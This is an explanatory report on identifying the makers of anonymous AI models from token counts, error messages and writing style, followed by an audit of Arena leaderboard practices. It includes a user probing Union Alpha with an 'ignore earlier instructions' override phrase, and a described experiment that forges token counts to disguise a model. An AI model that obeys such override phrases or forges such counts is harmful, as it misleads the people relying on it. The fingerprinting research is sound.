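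To narrow down the version, Xi compared settings in OpenRouter's catalogue. Of the 48 models with Ox Alpha's context length, six also had the same output limit, and three of those had the same reasoning settings: Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an entry for the latest GLM. Xi also matched the types of input, which left one model out of 422. But GLM-5.3 accepted only text, so the remaining entry seems to have been Ox Alpha's own, which is no evidence of its version.

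The settings favoured GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2, but partly by luck. The finished GLM-5.3-Flash has a context length of 1,310,720. If Z.ai had used that figure in the test, Ox Alpha would not have matched GLM-5.3. Xi also wrote the paper after the reveal and had not published a prediction beforehand, although the measurements date from 23 August. Davis's public report is better evidence that outsiders could name Z.ai in advance.

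### What the other traces added

Davis considered video his strongest evidence. A model turns a video into tokens by selecting frames and dividing each one into pieces, and companies do this in different ways. He sent four test clips to Ox Alpha and to GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Z.ai model that handles video, and each clip used exactly the same number of tokens in both models. Both ignored the video's frame rate, used about 147 tokens per second of video and adjusted for resolution in the same way.

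Z.ai's older GLM-4.6V counted video differently, as did Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Because the video test distinguished between generations of Z.ai's own models, it was more specific than a general resemblance to them.

张 reported that Ox Alpha's errors matched those of Z.ai's existing models, with the same unusual code, 1210, and server messages in Chinese. Error messages come from the software that serves a model, whereas a tokeniser comes with the model wherever it runs. The match therefore suggested that requests were reaching Z.ai's own systems.

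Some traces supported only weak conclusions. Ox Alpha and GLM-5V did not accept audio, while MiMo v2.5 did. This was evidence against Ox Alpha being a MiMo model, but Xiaomi could have built one without audio. Ox Alpha also used about 1.3 emoji per thousand characters, close to the rate for the GLM and Qwen models and well above that for Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok. This was also weak evidence, because a company can change a model's emoji use with one line of instructions.

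Riley (2026) reported in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine tests in modelprint, a tool that compares anonymous services with known models. The matches included all four token counts, while no other company's best candidate matched more than two of those four. The tool's developer, who goes by unclecode, nevertheless wrote that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity".

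Another company could have adapted one of the models that Z.ai publishes openly. A reseller could also forward every request to Z.ai, so that even the error messages would be Z.ai's. The security company Netcraft found imitation "Ox Alpha" chat sites that appear to have relayed requests in this way. The sites' answers would have carried the model's usual traces, even though their operators had no connection to its developer.

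A reseller was very unlikely to be behind the free offer, because a company with no link to Z.ai would have had to buy trillions of tokens from it and give them away. Together with the traces, this left little doubt that Z.ai had made the model.

Z.ai confirmed on 26 August, six days after the launch, that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now gives that name. Davis had correctly identified the company and the series, but not the kind of model. He found that Ox Alpha wrote at nearly the same speed as GLM-5V-Turbo, which uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token, and inferred that the two models were about the same size. Ox Alpha used 18 billion of its 320 billion weights for each token and had a new architecture.

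As with gpt2-chatbot, the speed users saw was misleading. Z.ai said that Ox Alpha had run entirely on Chinese-made chips, the company's first attempt to serve so much traffic that way. The traces outsiders collected had not revealed this.

### Was Ox Alpha better than its rivals?

Davis also tested Ox Alpha on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and it passed eight out of ten. He gave scores of 65% for Claude Fable 5, 62% for GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and 52% for GPT-5.6-sol, so Ox Alpha's 80% looked like a clear lead.

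Ten tasks are too few to show one. If a model passes k of n tasks, so that p = k/n, a standard formula for the range of true pass rates that fit the result is

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval. For eight passes out of ten, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, which includes the scores of all four rivals. A model with a true pass rate of 65% would pass at least eight tasks out of ten about 26% of the time. Even a model with a true pass rate of 52% would do so about 7% of the time.

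The comparison was also uneven because, as 李 noted, the models had not all made the same number of attempts. On one task that Ox Alpha passed on the first try, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6 had each failed four times. The rivals' scores were therefore probably averages of about four attempts per task, which makes them less affected by chance than Ox Alpha's. Ox Alpha's success on that task is less impressive than the rivals' failures make it look, since it succeeded only once and people noticed the task because of the result.

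Davis himself warned that the sample was small, and then ran the full set. Riley reported that, by 23 August, Ox Alpha had performed about as well as GPT-5.6-sol at its medium setting. This may have been the same run as the larger retest for which 极客公园 reported a score of about 63%. Three days later, 张 was still reporting the 80% score and saying that independent retests broadly agreed with it.

Ox Alpha didn't lead in other tests either. It scored 87.5% on Kingbench, against 91.25% for GLM-5.3, according to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*. On INDUCTION, a test of abstract reasoning, the researcher Serafim Batzoglou found it behind GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro and only slightly ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash. 极客公园 reported that he had to send 551 requests to get 87 usable answers because so many responses were blank or errors. He couldn't tell whether the model or OpenRouter's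 connection to it was at fault.

Ox Alpha's main advance was therefore in cost, not capability. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3-Flash, which has half as many weights as GLM-5.2, outperformed it at a tenth of the price. Users couldn't see a price because the test was free, but the offer of 100 trillion tokens a day suggested that the model was cheap to run. Davis noticed that the offer limited how large the model could plausibly be, but still guessed more than twice the actual number of active weights.

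### Wrong guesses

Some people drew a different conclusion about Ox Alpha's tokeniser. Riley mentioned a claim that it was cl100k_base, an OpenAI encoding. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* repeated this as fact and added that speculation had shifted from Chinese companies towards Microsoft's forthcoming MAI 2.

The choice of test strings may explain the mistake. In davedean's Pony Alpha test, GLM-4 and Meta's Llama 3 gave the same count for every string of English or computer code but differed on digits, Chinese and Russian. Someone who tested Ox Alpha mainly in English could have matched it to the wrong family.

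Hunter Alpha had caused similar confusion in March 2026, when many people took it for a DeepSeek model. Technical evidence against this was circulating before Xiaomi claimed the model. AI CERTs quoted an analyst who said the underlying model was "absolutely not DeepSeek", and reported hints of a link with Xiaomi's MiMo. About eight days after the launch, Xiaomi confirmed that Hunter Alpha was an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, written in August, still described Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek's V4.

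Technical tests of Union Alpha misled people in September 2026. AI前线 collected guesses about the model's identity, including GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, an update of Claude Opus, GLM 5.4, Qwen 4.0 and a new Mistral model. One user guessed GPT-6 Luna because the model seemed clever, wrote like GPT and arrived in a week when Sam Altman had promised a big launch. When the user then told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and name its developer, it answered ChatGPT and OpenAI.

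The same user found that Union Alpha answered politically sensitive questions directly, and took this as a sign that the model was not Chinese. Another person cited these direct answers to argue that its maker was American or European, possibly Mistral. AI前线 pointed out that a company can adjust what a model refuses to discuss late in development, and can disguise the model's style with hidden instructions.

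Three people used token counts to try to identify Union Alpha, and each got a different answer. The user who favoured OpenAI found that 13 of 21 short tests fitted Llama 3. Another concluded that the model was a Qwen, and the third thought its tokeniser was identical to that of GLM-5 and later models. Another user objected that a new GLM would probably have a context length of about a million tokens, as Ox Alpha had, while Union Alpha's was only 262,144.

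The user who found the resemblance to Llama 3 also noticed, more importantly, that the same input could produce different token counts. An ordinary tokeniser always divides the same text in the same way, so either the hidden text was changing, the service was altering or miscounting the numbers, or requests were going to more than one model. Subtraction can't identify a tokeniser in any of these cases. Xi's method therefore discards prompts with unstable counts, and a tester who discarded them all would have had to leave Union Alpha unidentified.

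Union Alpha turned out to be Pareto, from a company called Unbiased. None of the guesses listed by AI前线 named that company. Testers had compared Union Alpha with models from well-known companies, and a comparison like this always yields a closest match, even when the real maker is not included. OpenRouter lists Union Alpha as multimodal (able to handle more than text) but does not specify whether Unbiased trained it from scratch, adapted an openly published model or combined several. If Unbiased adapted a Qwen or GLM model, one of the testers was right about the model family but wrong about the maker.

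Claims about Union Alpha's strength also conflicted. One user reported a DeepSWE score of 74, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. Another ran 157 varied tests, and Union Alpha passed 136, one fewer than a Qwen model running locally.

### How a provider can hide the traces

Providers and distributors can remove some of these clues. *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider*, from the coding tool Roo Code, describes replacing a provider's error messages with generic ones because the originals could reveal who it was. A service can also withhold token counts. Xi could not apply the tokeniser test to Big Pickle because OpenCode's service did not supply usable counts, and could only tentatively guess from the model's context length that it was GLM-5 or GLM-5.1.

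Forged token counts are a more serious problem than missing ones. In one experiment, Xi set up a service that claimed to run GLM-5.3 but sent every request to a Kimi model and reported the token counts that GLM-5.3 would have given. The forged counts passed the tokeniser test. When Xi asked the model what it was, however, the reply identified it as Kimi, from Moonshot. That check would probably fail against a real stealth model, since about 300 such questions had failed to identify Ox Alpha, and Union Alpha had named the wrong company as its maker.

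## Controlled experiments on identifying a model from its answers

Anyone using an anonymous model can see its answers, whereas the provider can withhold or forge token counts. Users often claim to recognise a model from its writing style, and one user took Union Alpha for a GPT model. Researchers have measured how often software can correctly identify a model from its answers, using models whose identity they already knew.

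### How a classifier learns a model's style

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, treated the task as a yes-or-no question: given a prompt and an answer, did a particular target model write the answer? Their simplest classifier, a program that sorts answers into "target" and "other", takes five steps to build and test:

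1. Choose a prompt and put it to the target model 50 times. The answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
2. Collect 50 answers to the same prompt from a mixture of other models.
3. Count how often each word appears in each answer, ignoring the order of the words.
4. Use 80 of the 100 answers to find a weight for each word. Words that the target uses more than other models do get positive weights, and words it uses less get negative ones.
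5. Run the classifier on the remaining 20 answers and count how many it gets right.

To judge a new answer, the classifier multiplies each word's count c by its weight w and adds the results to a constant b:

s = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second line turns the score into a probability, using the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula. A common alternative to word counts is an embedding, a list of numbers that another language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. The remaining steps are the same.

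Huang and colleagues tested 22 models on eight types of prompt, including coding, maths and chat in five languages, with 200 prompts of each type. On English chat, they used word counts to identify the model correctly 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models they listed, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy passed 95% with the best prompts, which were often mathematical or in languages other than English. Using only the number of words in an answer gave 67% to 78% accuracy.

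These figures would be worse on a real voting site, where the target would write a smaller share of the answers than the half it wrote in the test. If 22 models are equally likely to appear, about one answer in 22 is the target's. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of the target's answers and 5% of everyone else's. Out of every 100 answers, it will accept about 4.3 from the target and 4.8 from other models, so more than half of its matches will be wrong.

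### Accuracy with known models

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to identify which of 25 models wrote an answer. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, on each model's answers to up to 4,000 prompts, and tested it on 1,000 answers per model to new prompts. The classifier ranked the right model first about 79% of the time and in its top five about 97% of the time. Random guessing would rank the right model first 4% of the time.

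Min and colleagues also tested the classifier on answers from Arena. With new prompts, it correctly identified the model behind 161 of 180 answers, or 89%. Those answers came from only three of the 25 models, so the result doesn't show that identification is easier on the live site than in the laboratory.

In *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026), the classifier sees two answers to the same question and has to pick the one from the target model. The difficulty in training such a classifier is that most other models' answers are too easy to rule out. Cho and Kim therefore trained a small model to imitate the target, then blended its weights with the ones it had started from:

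blend = (1 − α) × original + α × imitation

The blend's answers somewhat resemble the target's when α is 0.5, and resemble them more closely at 0.75. The classifier learned to rank the target's real answers above the blend's, and the blend's above those of other models. Training started with the easier imitations and moved on to the harder ones.

Cho and Kim used 12 models from six families and kept 200 questions for the test. These are some of their results on questions from Arena users, where guessing would again give 50%:

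| Target | Compared with | Word counts | InterPol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All 11 others, average | 71% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | All 11 others, average | 85% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 11 others, average | 89% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 100% |

Word counts performed worse in Cho and Kim's experiment than in the one by Huang and colleagues, probably because Cho and Kim's classifiers had to recognise the target's style in answers to questions that were not in their training data. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each prompt, using dozens of answers to that prompt.

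Cho and Kim collected answers from the commercial models with random word choice switched off, but left it on for the openly published ones. This might have made identification too easy, because a classifier could have learned to detect the setting rather than the model. To check, they collected Gemini's test answers again with randomness on. Accuracy on their other set of questions barely changed, from 94.6% to 94.9%.

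### What reveals a model, and what hides it

The most detailed study of these traces is *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026). It used 799 prompts and one model from each of eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. A classifier that combined several kinds of evidence identified the right model from a single answer 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

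Word choice provided most of the evidence. Patterns of words and letters alone gave 80% accuracy, while layout, punctuation and length together gave only 52%. Modarres and colleagues then had a language model paraphrase every answer. They also cut words from the beginning and end of each answer and removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 56%, which was still more than four times the rate for guessing.

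This suggests that a developer can't easily disguise a model by changing its tone or its use of bullet points. However, the experiment did not test the hidden instructions that a stealth model may have. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of fingerprinting methods, warns that such instructions, the prompt and the amount of randomness in the answers all affect identification.

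How accurately a classifier can identify a model depends heavily on the type of request. When Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on a new set of prompts, it identified the correct model for 95% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, 88% of creative writing, and only 36% of rewrites of a given text, because the original text largely determines what a rewrite says. Asking an unnamed model for advice or a story is therefore more likely to identify it than asking for a rewrite.

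Closely related models are much harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues compared four of Meta's Llama models in pairs, and their combined classifier was right 61% to 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The hardest pair differed only in size. They also adjusted a model in small steps towards a version with extra training in maths. The final version was fairly easy to distinguish from the original, but versions of a Llama model one step apart were nearly indistinguishable.

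Models from different companies can also be hard to tell apart. Cho and Kim's method distinguished Gemini 2.5 Pro from Z.ai's GLM-4.6 only 58% of the time, and from DeepSeek V3.1 about 71% of the time. It was also no better at separating GPT-4o from a small Qwen model than from GPT-4o-mini. These results may be partly due to the method, since an ordinary classifier did slightly better on Gemini when the competitors were all highly rated.

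### Models with no labelled samples

All these classifiers learned from answers whose authors the researchers knew. Nobody outside the developer has such samples for an unreleased model. Researchers therefore distinguish three tasks:

- **Closed-set identification** means choosing the author from a fixed list that is certain to include it.
- **Open-set detection** allows the answer "none of the known models".
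- **Family resemblance** means finding the known models that an unknown one is most like.

The accuracies above are for closed-set identification, where the classifier chooses from a fixed list of models. It will misidentify any unreleased model that is not on the list, however accurate it was in the experiments. When Cho and Kim included some competitors that were unfamiliar to the classifier, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, but the target was always a familiar model.

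*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested open-set detection, which means recognizing that a text comes from a model the classifier wasn't trained on. The researchers had ten leading models write whole books, averaging 49,000 words, and trained classifiers on nine models at a time, hiding the tenth. They counted low-confidence answers as "unknown". With plenty of training books, the four strongest existing methods scored 0.94 to 0.96 out of 1 on familiar models but only 0.28 to 0.49 on the hidden one. The best of the researchers' own methods scored 0.58 on the hidden model.

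The same method classified every book by a human author as unfamiliar, so it separated human writing from machine writing perfectly in this small test, but it often mistook a new model for an old one. A book also contains far more evidence than a tester would normally collect from a chatbot.

When the classifiers misidentified a hidden model, they often chose another from the same family, such as GPT-5.1 for GPT-4.1, so some of their mistakes would still correctly identify the developer.

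Open-set detection has worked better for image generators, which companies also test anonymously, as Google did with nano-banana. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 17 generators and tested on ten others. Given an image from a generator in its training set and an image from a new generator, the classifier was more confident about the first roughly 90% of the time. But it confidently attributed images from DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 to generators in its training set. Adapted versions of the training generators were the hardest to recognise as new.

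Xi tried an older text-based tool, LLMmap, on two recent Z.ai models, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. LLMmap uses eight set questions and had identified 42 models with more than 95% accuracy, but its samples dated from before July 2024 and included almost no Chinese models. Xi put each question to each model three times, and 14 of the 16 sets of answers changed between attempts. The answers didn't distinguish the two models. They are close relatives, which made them hard to tell apart, and LLMmap might still have recognised their family if it had had newer samples.

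### Can resemblance identify the developer?

Testers can usually hope to detect only an unreleased model's resemblance to a model family. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) measured family resemblance across 165 models using very short answers. Each model named a random number, colour, animal or city, among other things, in four languages. Models strongly favour particular answers to such questions, whereas people's answers would vary. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

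Bruckner compared how often each pair of models gave each answer, then assigned every model to the family of its nearest neighbour. The assignments were correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing. This result is more relevant to anonymous testing than the higher closed-set figures, because the method had to assign each model to a family without using any samples of that model.

The test's reliability varied widely between model families. When the nearest neighbour was a GLM, the tested model was always a GLM, but when it was a Qwen, the tested model was a Qwen only half the time. The test placed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Ant Group's Ling-2.6-1T among Alibaba's Qwen models. Close relatives of these two models had appeared on OpenRouter as Hunter Alpha and Elephant Alpha. If those relatives answered similarly, the test would have attributed both to the wrong company.

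Further training can also hide a model's origins. Nvidia adapted a Llama 3.3 model, and the result was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. The test also cannot cover every stealth model. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because reasoning may change their spontaneous choices. Ox Alpha is one such model, according to Xi's data.

### What a style match is worth

A style match should change how likely we think each developer is, but the size of the change depends on how often other developers' models would match too. Bayes' rule gives the calculation. If h is the chance that a model from developer A matches A's style, and mᵢ is the chance that a model from developer i matches it, then

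P(A | match) = P(A) × h / [ P(A) × h + sum of P(i) × mᵢ over the other developers ]

Suppose one of five developers, A to E, might have made an unnamed model. Based on their release schedules, we give A a 20% chance and B a 35% chance, and divide the rest among C, D and E. We then find that the model's answers match A's style.

Bruckner's results provide a set of error rates. In a test of whether a service was running the model it claimed to run, the method could be set so that it wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. Rounding these figures gives a hit rate of 93% and a false-match rate of 7%. For A, the calculation is

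0.20 × 0.93 / (0.20 × 0.93 + 0.80 × 0.07) ≈ 0.77

The match raises A's probability from 20% to 77%. The 77% figure is optimistic for an unreleased model, because Bruckner compared samples of the same model, and a developer's next model may write differently from its last.

Suppose B trained its model partly on answers from A's model, a common practice called distillation. B's model might then match A's style, say, 60% of the time, while the others still match it 7% of the time.

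| Developer | Before the match | After, no imitation | After, if B imitates A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 77% | 44% |
| B | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| C | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| D | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| E | 10% | 3% | 2% |

The model writes like A's, yet B is now slightly more likely to have made it. Collecting more answers wouldn't necessarily help, because they might only confirm a resemblance that would exist whether A made the model or B trained it on answers from A's model. A feature that distillation doesn't copy would be more useful evidence. Ox Alpha's tokeniser match was evidence of this kind, since a developer can train on another model's answers without adopting its tokeniser.

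Bruckner found one case where a style match would have been almost useless for telling which of two companies made a model. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's answers were as close to those of a Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. Bruckner did not establish why.

Distillation doesn't always produce such a close copy. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish three distilled models from their teacher models 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time. But they trained their classifiers on samples from both models in each pair. A tester who knows A's style but has never seen B's new model can't train such a classifier.

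The calculation also depends on which developers are listed. A developer left off the list, as Unbiased was in the guessing about Union Alpha, starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. A sensible list includes "somebody else", with its own false-match rate.

### Error rates for guesses

Individual cases rarely provide the rates this calculation needs. Davis was right about Ox Alpha's series, but one correct answer can't show whether "99% certain" was the right figure. Z.ai's count of the guesses about Pony Alpha, 55%, is closer to an error rate, but it combines people who had run tests with people who had only chatted with the model.

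Researchers can also overestimate a method's accuracy if they test it on the examples they used to develop it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* reports a method that worked perfectly during development. On new cases, the method could be applied only half the time, and when it was, it recognised only half of the related pairs. The study recommends setting the threshold for a match in advance and reporting inconclusive results separately from evidence that two models differ. Xi similarly argues that "cannot attribute" should be an acceptable result.

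Xi also suggests that testers publish dated predictions before a developer confirms a model's identity. They could post a coded version that keeps the guess secret but lets others check it later. This would produce an error rate for real anonymous tests that includes the wrong guesses people now forget. It would take time, because even a tester who correctly named the makers of all 20 anonymous releases in Xi's count would have shown only that their accuracy was at least 86%, by the same calculation as for Master's first twenty wins.

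## Audits: many private versions, one published score

Unlike Ox Alpha, most of the unreleased models on Arena in early 2025 named a developer when asked who made them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used their answers to count how many models each company was testing. The count matters because a company that tests many versions privately can choose to publish only the highest score, which may be partly due to luck.

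Eight of the study's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on Arena. They became suspicious in late 2024, when their Aya Expanse model seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. They asked Arena's organisers about this and learned that some companies were testing several unreleased versions at once.

### Asking chatbots who made them

The researchers gathered records of about two million battles, along with past leaderboards covering 243 public models from 42 developers. These records did not include the private tests, because Arena removes battles involving unreleased models before sharing its data.

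From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a script that opened 5,864 battles on the site, about 150 a day. It asked both chatbots "Who are you?" and sometimes also asked who had trained them. It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. After the vote, the site showed the chatbots' names or codenames, which the researchers could match to the answers. Arena filters out conversations that name a model, so the experiment should not have affected any model's rating. About 500 more battles came from Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images.

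The study traced 64 unreleased models to ten developers and could not trace another 14. Its appendix lists them by leaderboard, together with the public models that the script met:

| Developer | Unreleased, main leaderboard | Unreleased, image questions only | Public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 | 3 |
| Google | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 9 |
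| Nvidia | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Alibaba, Reka and StepFun | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Not traced | 14 | 0 | – |

These lists add up to 56 traced models on the main leaderboard and 75 on both, so the total of 64 is approximate. By any of these counts, about four in five of the unreleased models were traced to a developer. Three of the untraced models were named after Santa's reindeer ("dasher", "dancer" and "prancer"), which suggests that they had the same developer.

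The researchers could check the models' answers in only a few cases. All six of Cohere's own test models correctly named Cohere. Arena was also testing six "routers", programs that pass each question to another company's model. Five identified themselves as ChatGPT, and one named Google as the company that had trained it. The researchers credited these to Arena because they recognised the names from its research.

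The evidence linking 27 models to Meta was stronger for some than for others. One called "kronus" identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times, while two of the seven "unicorn-engine" models did so only once each. Meta publishes Llama openly, and other companies build on it. An adapted Llama that had not been trained to use a new name would have looked like Meta's own, although Nvidia's "march-chatbot-r" called itself Llama Nemotron and credited Nvidia.

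Still, the figure of 27 is probably close. Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Arena's published list of the study's supposed errors did not include the count.

### How the best of many scores misleads

For two evenly matched models, the measured win rate after n votes typically misses the true one by about 50/√n percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the typical error in the rating, s, is

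s ≈ 347/√n

That comes to 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Suppose a developer enters N equally good versions and publishes only the highest score. Because the versions are equally good, the highest score is the one with the largest upward error. A single version has a 2% chance of scoring more than 2s above its true strength, but among 27 versions there is a 46% chance that at least one will. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is about 2s too high.

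| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16s | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00s | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25s | 25 points | 14 points |

These gains are large enough to change the order at the top of Arena, where a new version of GPT-4o led by only 17 points in August 2024.

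In practice, the versions a company tests are not equally good. If their true strengths vary by a typical amount σ, the scores spread out more, and the best one stands further above the average:

average lead of the best score = c × √(σ² + s²)

Here c is the multiplier from the table (2.00 for 27 versions). If σ is 20 points and each version gets 3,000 votes, the best of 27 will score about 42 points above the average version.

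Most of such a lead would be real, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* treats all of it as bias. The share that reflects true strength is σ²/(σ² + s²), which is 91% in this example. The developer would have found a version that voters preferred by about 38 points, and luck would have added the other 4. Private testing therefore helps a developer choose a better model as well as get a lucky score, but only the luck makes the published rating wrong.

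### The simulation and the real test

The researchers simulated a family of models with an average rating of 1200, but they give inconsistent accounts of the result. In one passage, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. In another, testing ten raised it by about 100. By the formula above, the first result requires a typical spread in scores of 27 points and the second a spread of 65. The simulation shows that selection raises scores, but the size of the gain depends on the spread the researchers assumed.

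In March 2025 they also tried this on Arena itself, entering two copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore consistent with chance, which can easily move a model several places.

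Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. Cohere had rated both as strong candidates for release based on internal tests. A company in this position could use Arena to choose which version to publish, and would gain 38 points over publishing the less popular one.

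Each private version also gives a company prompts from Arena's users that it can use for training. When the researchers went from one version to three, their share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Some prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. The copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 65.9%, compared with 66.5% for the copy without Arena data. The results suggest that a model can get much better at the kind of question Arena users ask without gaining general knowledge. They don't show how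 many rating points the training would gain with human voters, because an AI judged the Arena-Hard answers.

### Llama 4: a high score for a model nobody could download

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, announced in a post that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on Arena (quoted in Willison, 2025). The score put it second, ahead of GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

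Users were puzzled because the Maverick they had downloaded did not seem that good. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers then discovered it was a different model from the one on Arena. The word "experimental" in Meta's announcement was accurate, but few readers would have understood from it that they could not get the high-scoring version.

On 8 April Arena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version, according to the statement in Willison (2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the downloadable version was in 32nd place by 12 April. It cautioned that the differences between models were often marginal, so the change in score may have been smaller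 than a fall of 30 places suggests.

The released model also ranked below the very top on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that the research group was tracking when it was released.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

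Meta tuned an experimental Llama 4 model for Arena's voters and released a different one. People often cite Llama 4 as an example of picking the best of 27 scores, but the known facts point to this mismatch instead. More votes would have made the experimental model's rating more precise, but the rating still would not have applied to the released model. Choosing among private versions may also have helped Meta, but the researchers could not see those versions' scores, so outsiders don't know how much.

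### What Arena's operators replied

LMArena, as Arena was then called, disputed the study on several points, including the size of the effect. It said that choosing the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes came in. For identical versions, the study's formula gives an upper limit of 17.7 points, while the exact calculation gives 14, which is closer to LMArena's figure.

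LMArena was also right that the researchers had chosen the spread used in their simulation, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It complained that *The Leaderboard Illusion* had left out those margins, which the paper's text now includes.

One dispute was about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the leaderboard's data, and put the share at 40.9%. The study now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for downloadable models with more restrictive licences. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

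LMArena said that any developer could submit as many private versions as it liked, as long as the site had capacity, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But this policy is of little use to developers that don't know about it. Cohere entered its first private versions only for this study, after the organisers told its researchers that others were doing so. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

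LMArena denied that the practice was secret, citing the policy on unreleased models it had published in March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple versions. The public could have known about private testing, but the 2024 policy did not say explicitly that one company might run dozens of tests.

The operators also defended private testing itself, arguing that users benefit if early feedback helps a company find the version people like best. The study accepts that private testing has good reasons behind it and objects mainly to secrecy about the results. It recommended that Arena publish every private score and limit how many versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three.

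LMArena had first responded to the study by saying that it published a score only for the model a company released, so nobody could report their highest result. Willison was disappointed because he thought the response did not address the paper's point. The rule stops a company from claiming a score for a model it has abandoned, but a company can still test 27 versions and release the one with the highest score. The rule had also failed a few weeks earlier, when Meta's experimental model reached second place.

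The researchers stood by their main finding. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, its abstract referred to "one provider" instead of Meta but still gave the number of private versions as 27.

### The rules since then

Arena changed its policy within a month. Under the policy dated 27 May 2025 (LMArena, 2025), all developers could test multiple versions of a model. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

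New votes reduce the effect of luck, but slowly if Arena combines them with the old ones. With 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of the excess due to luck would remain. For the best of 27 equally good versions, that is about 8 of the original 13 points. Removing 90% of the excess would take 27,000 new votes.

Arena introduced its current "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The tag applies regardless of how many versions the developer entered, but the rule no longer includes the number of new votes a model needs to lose the tag.

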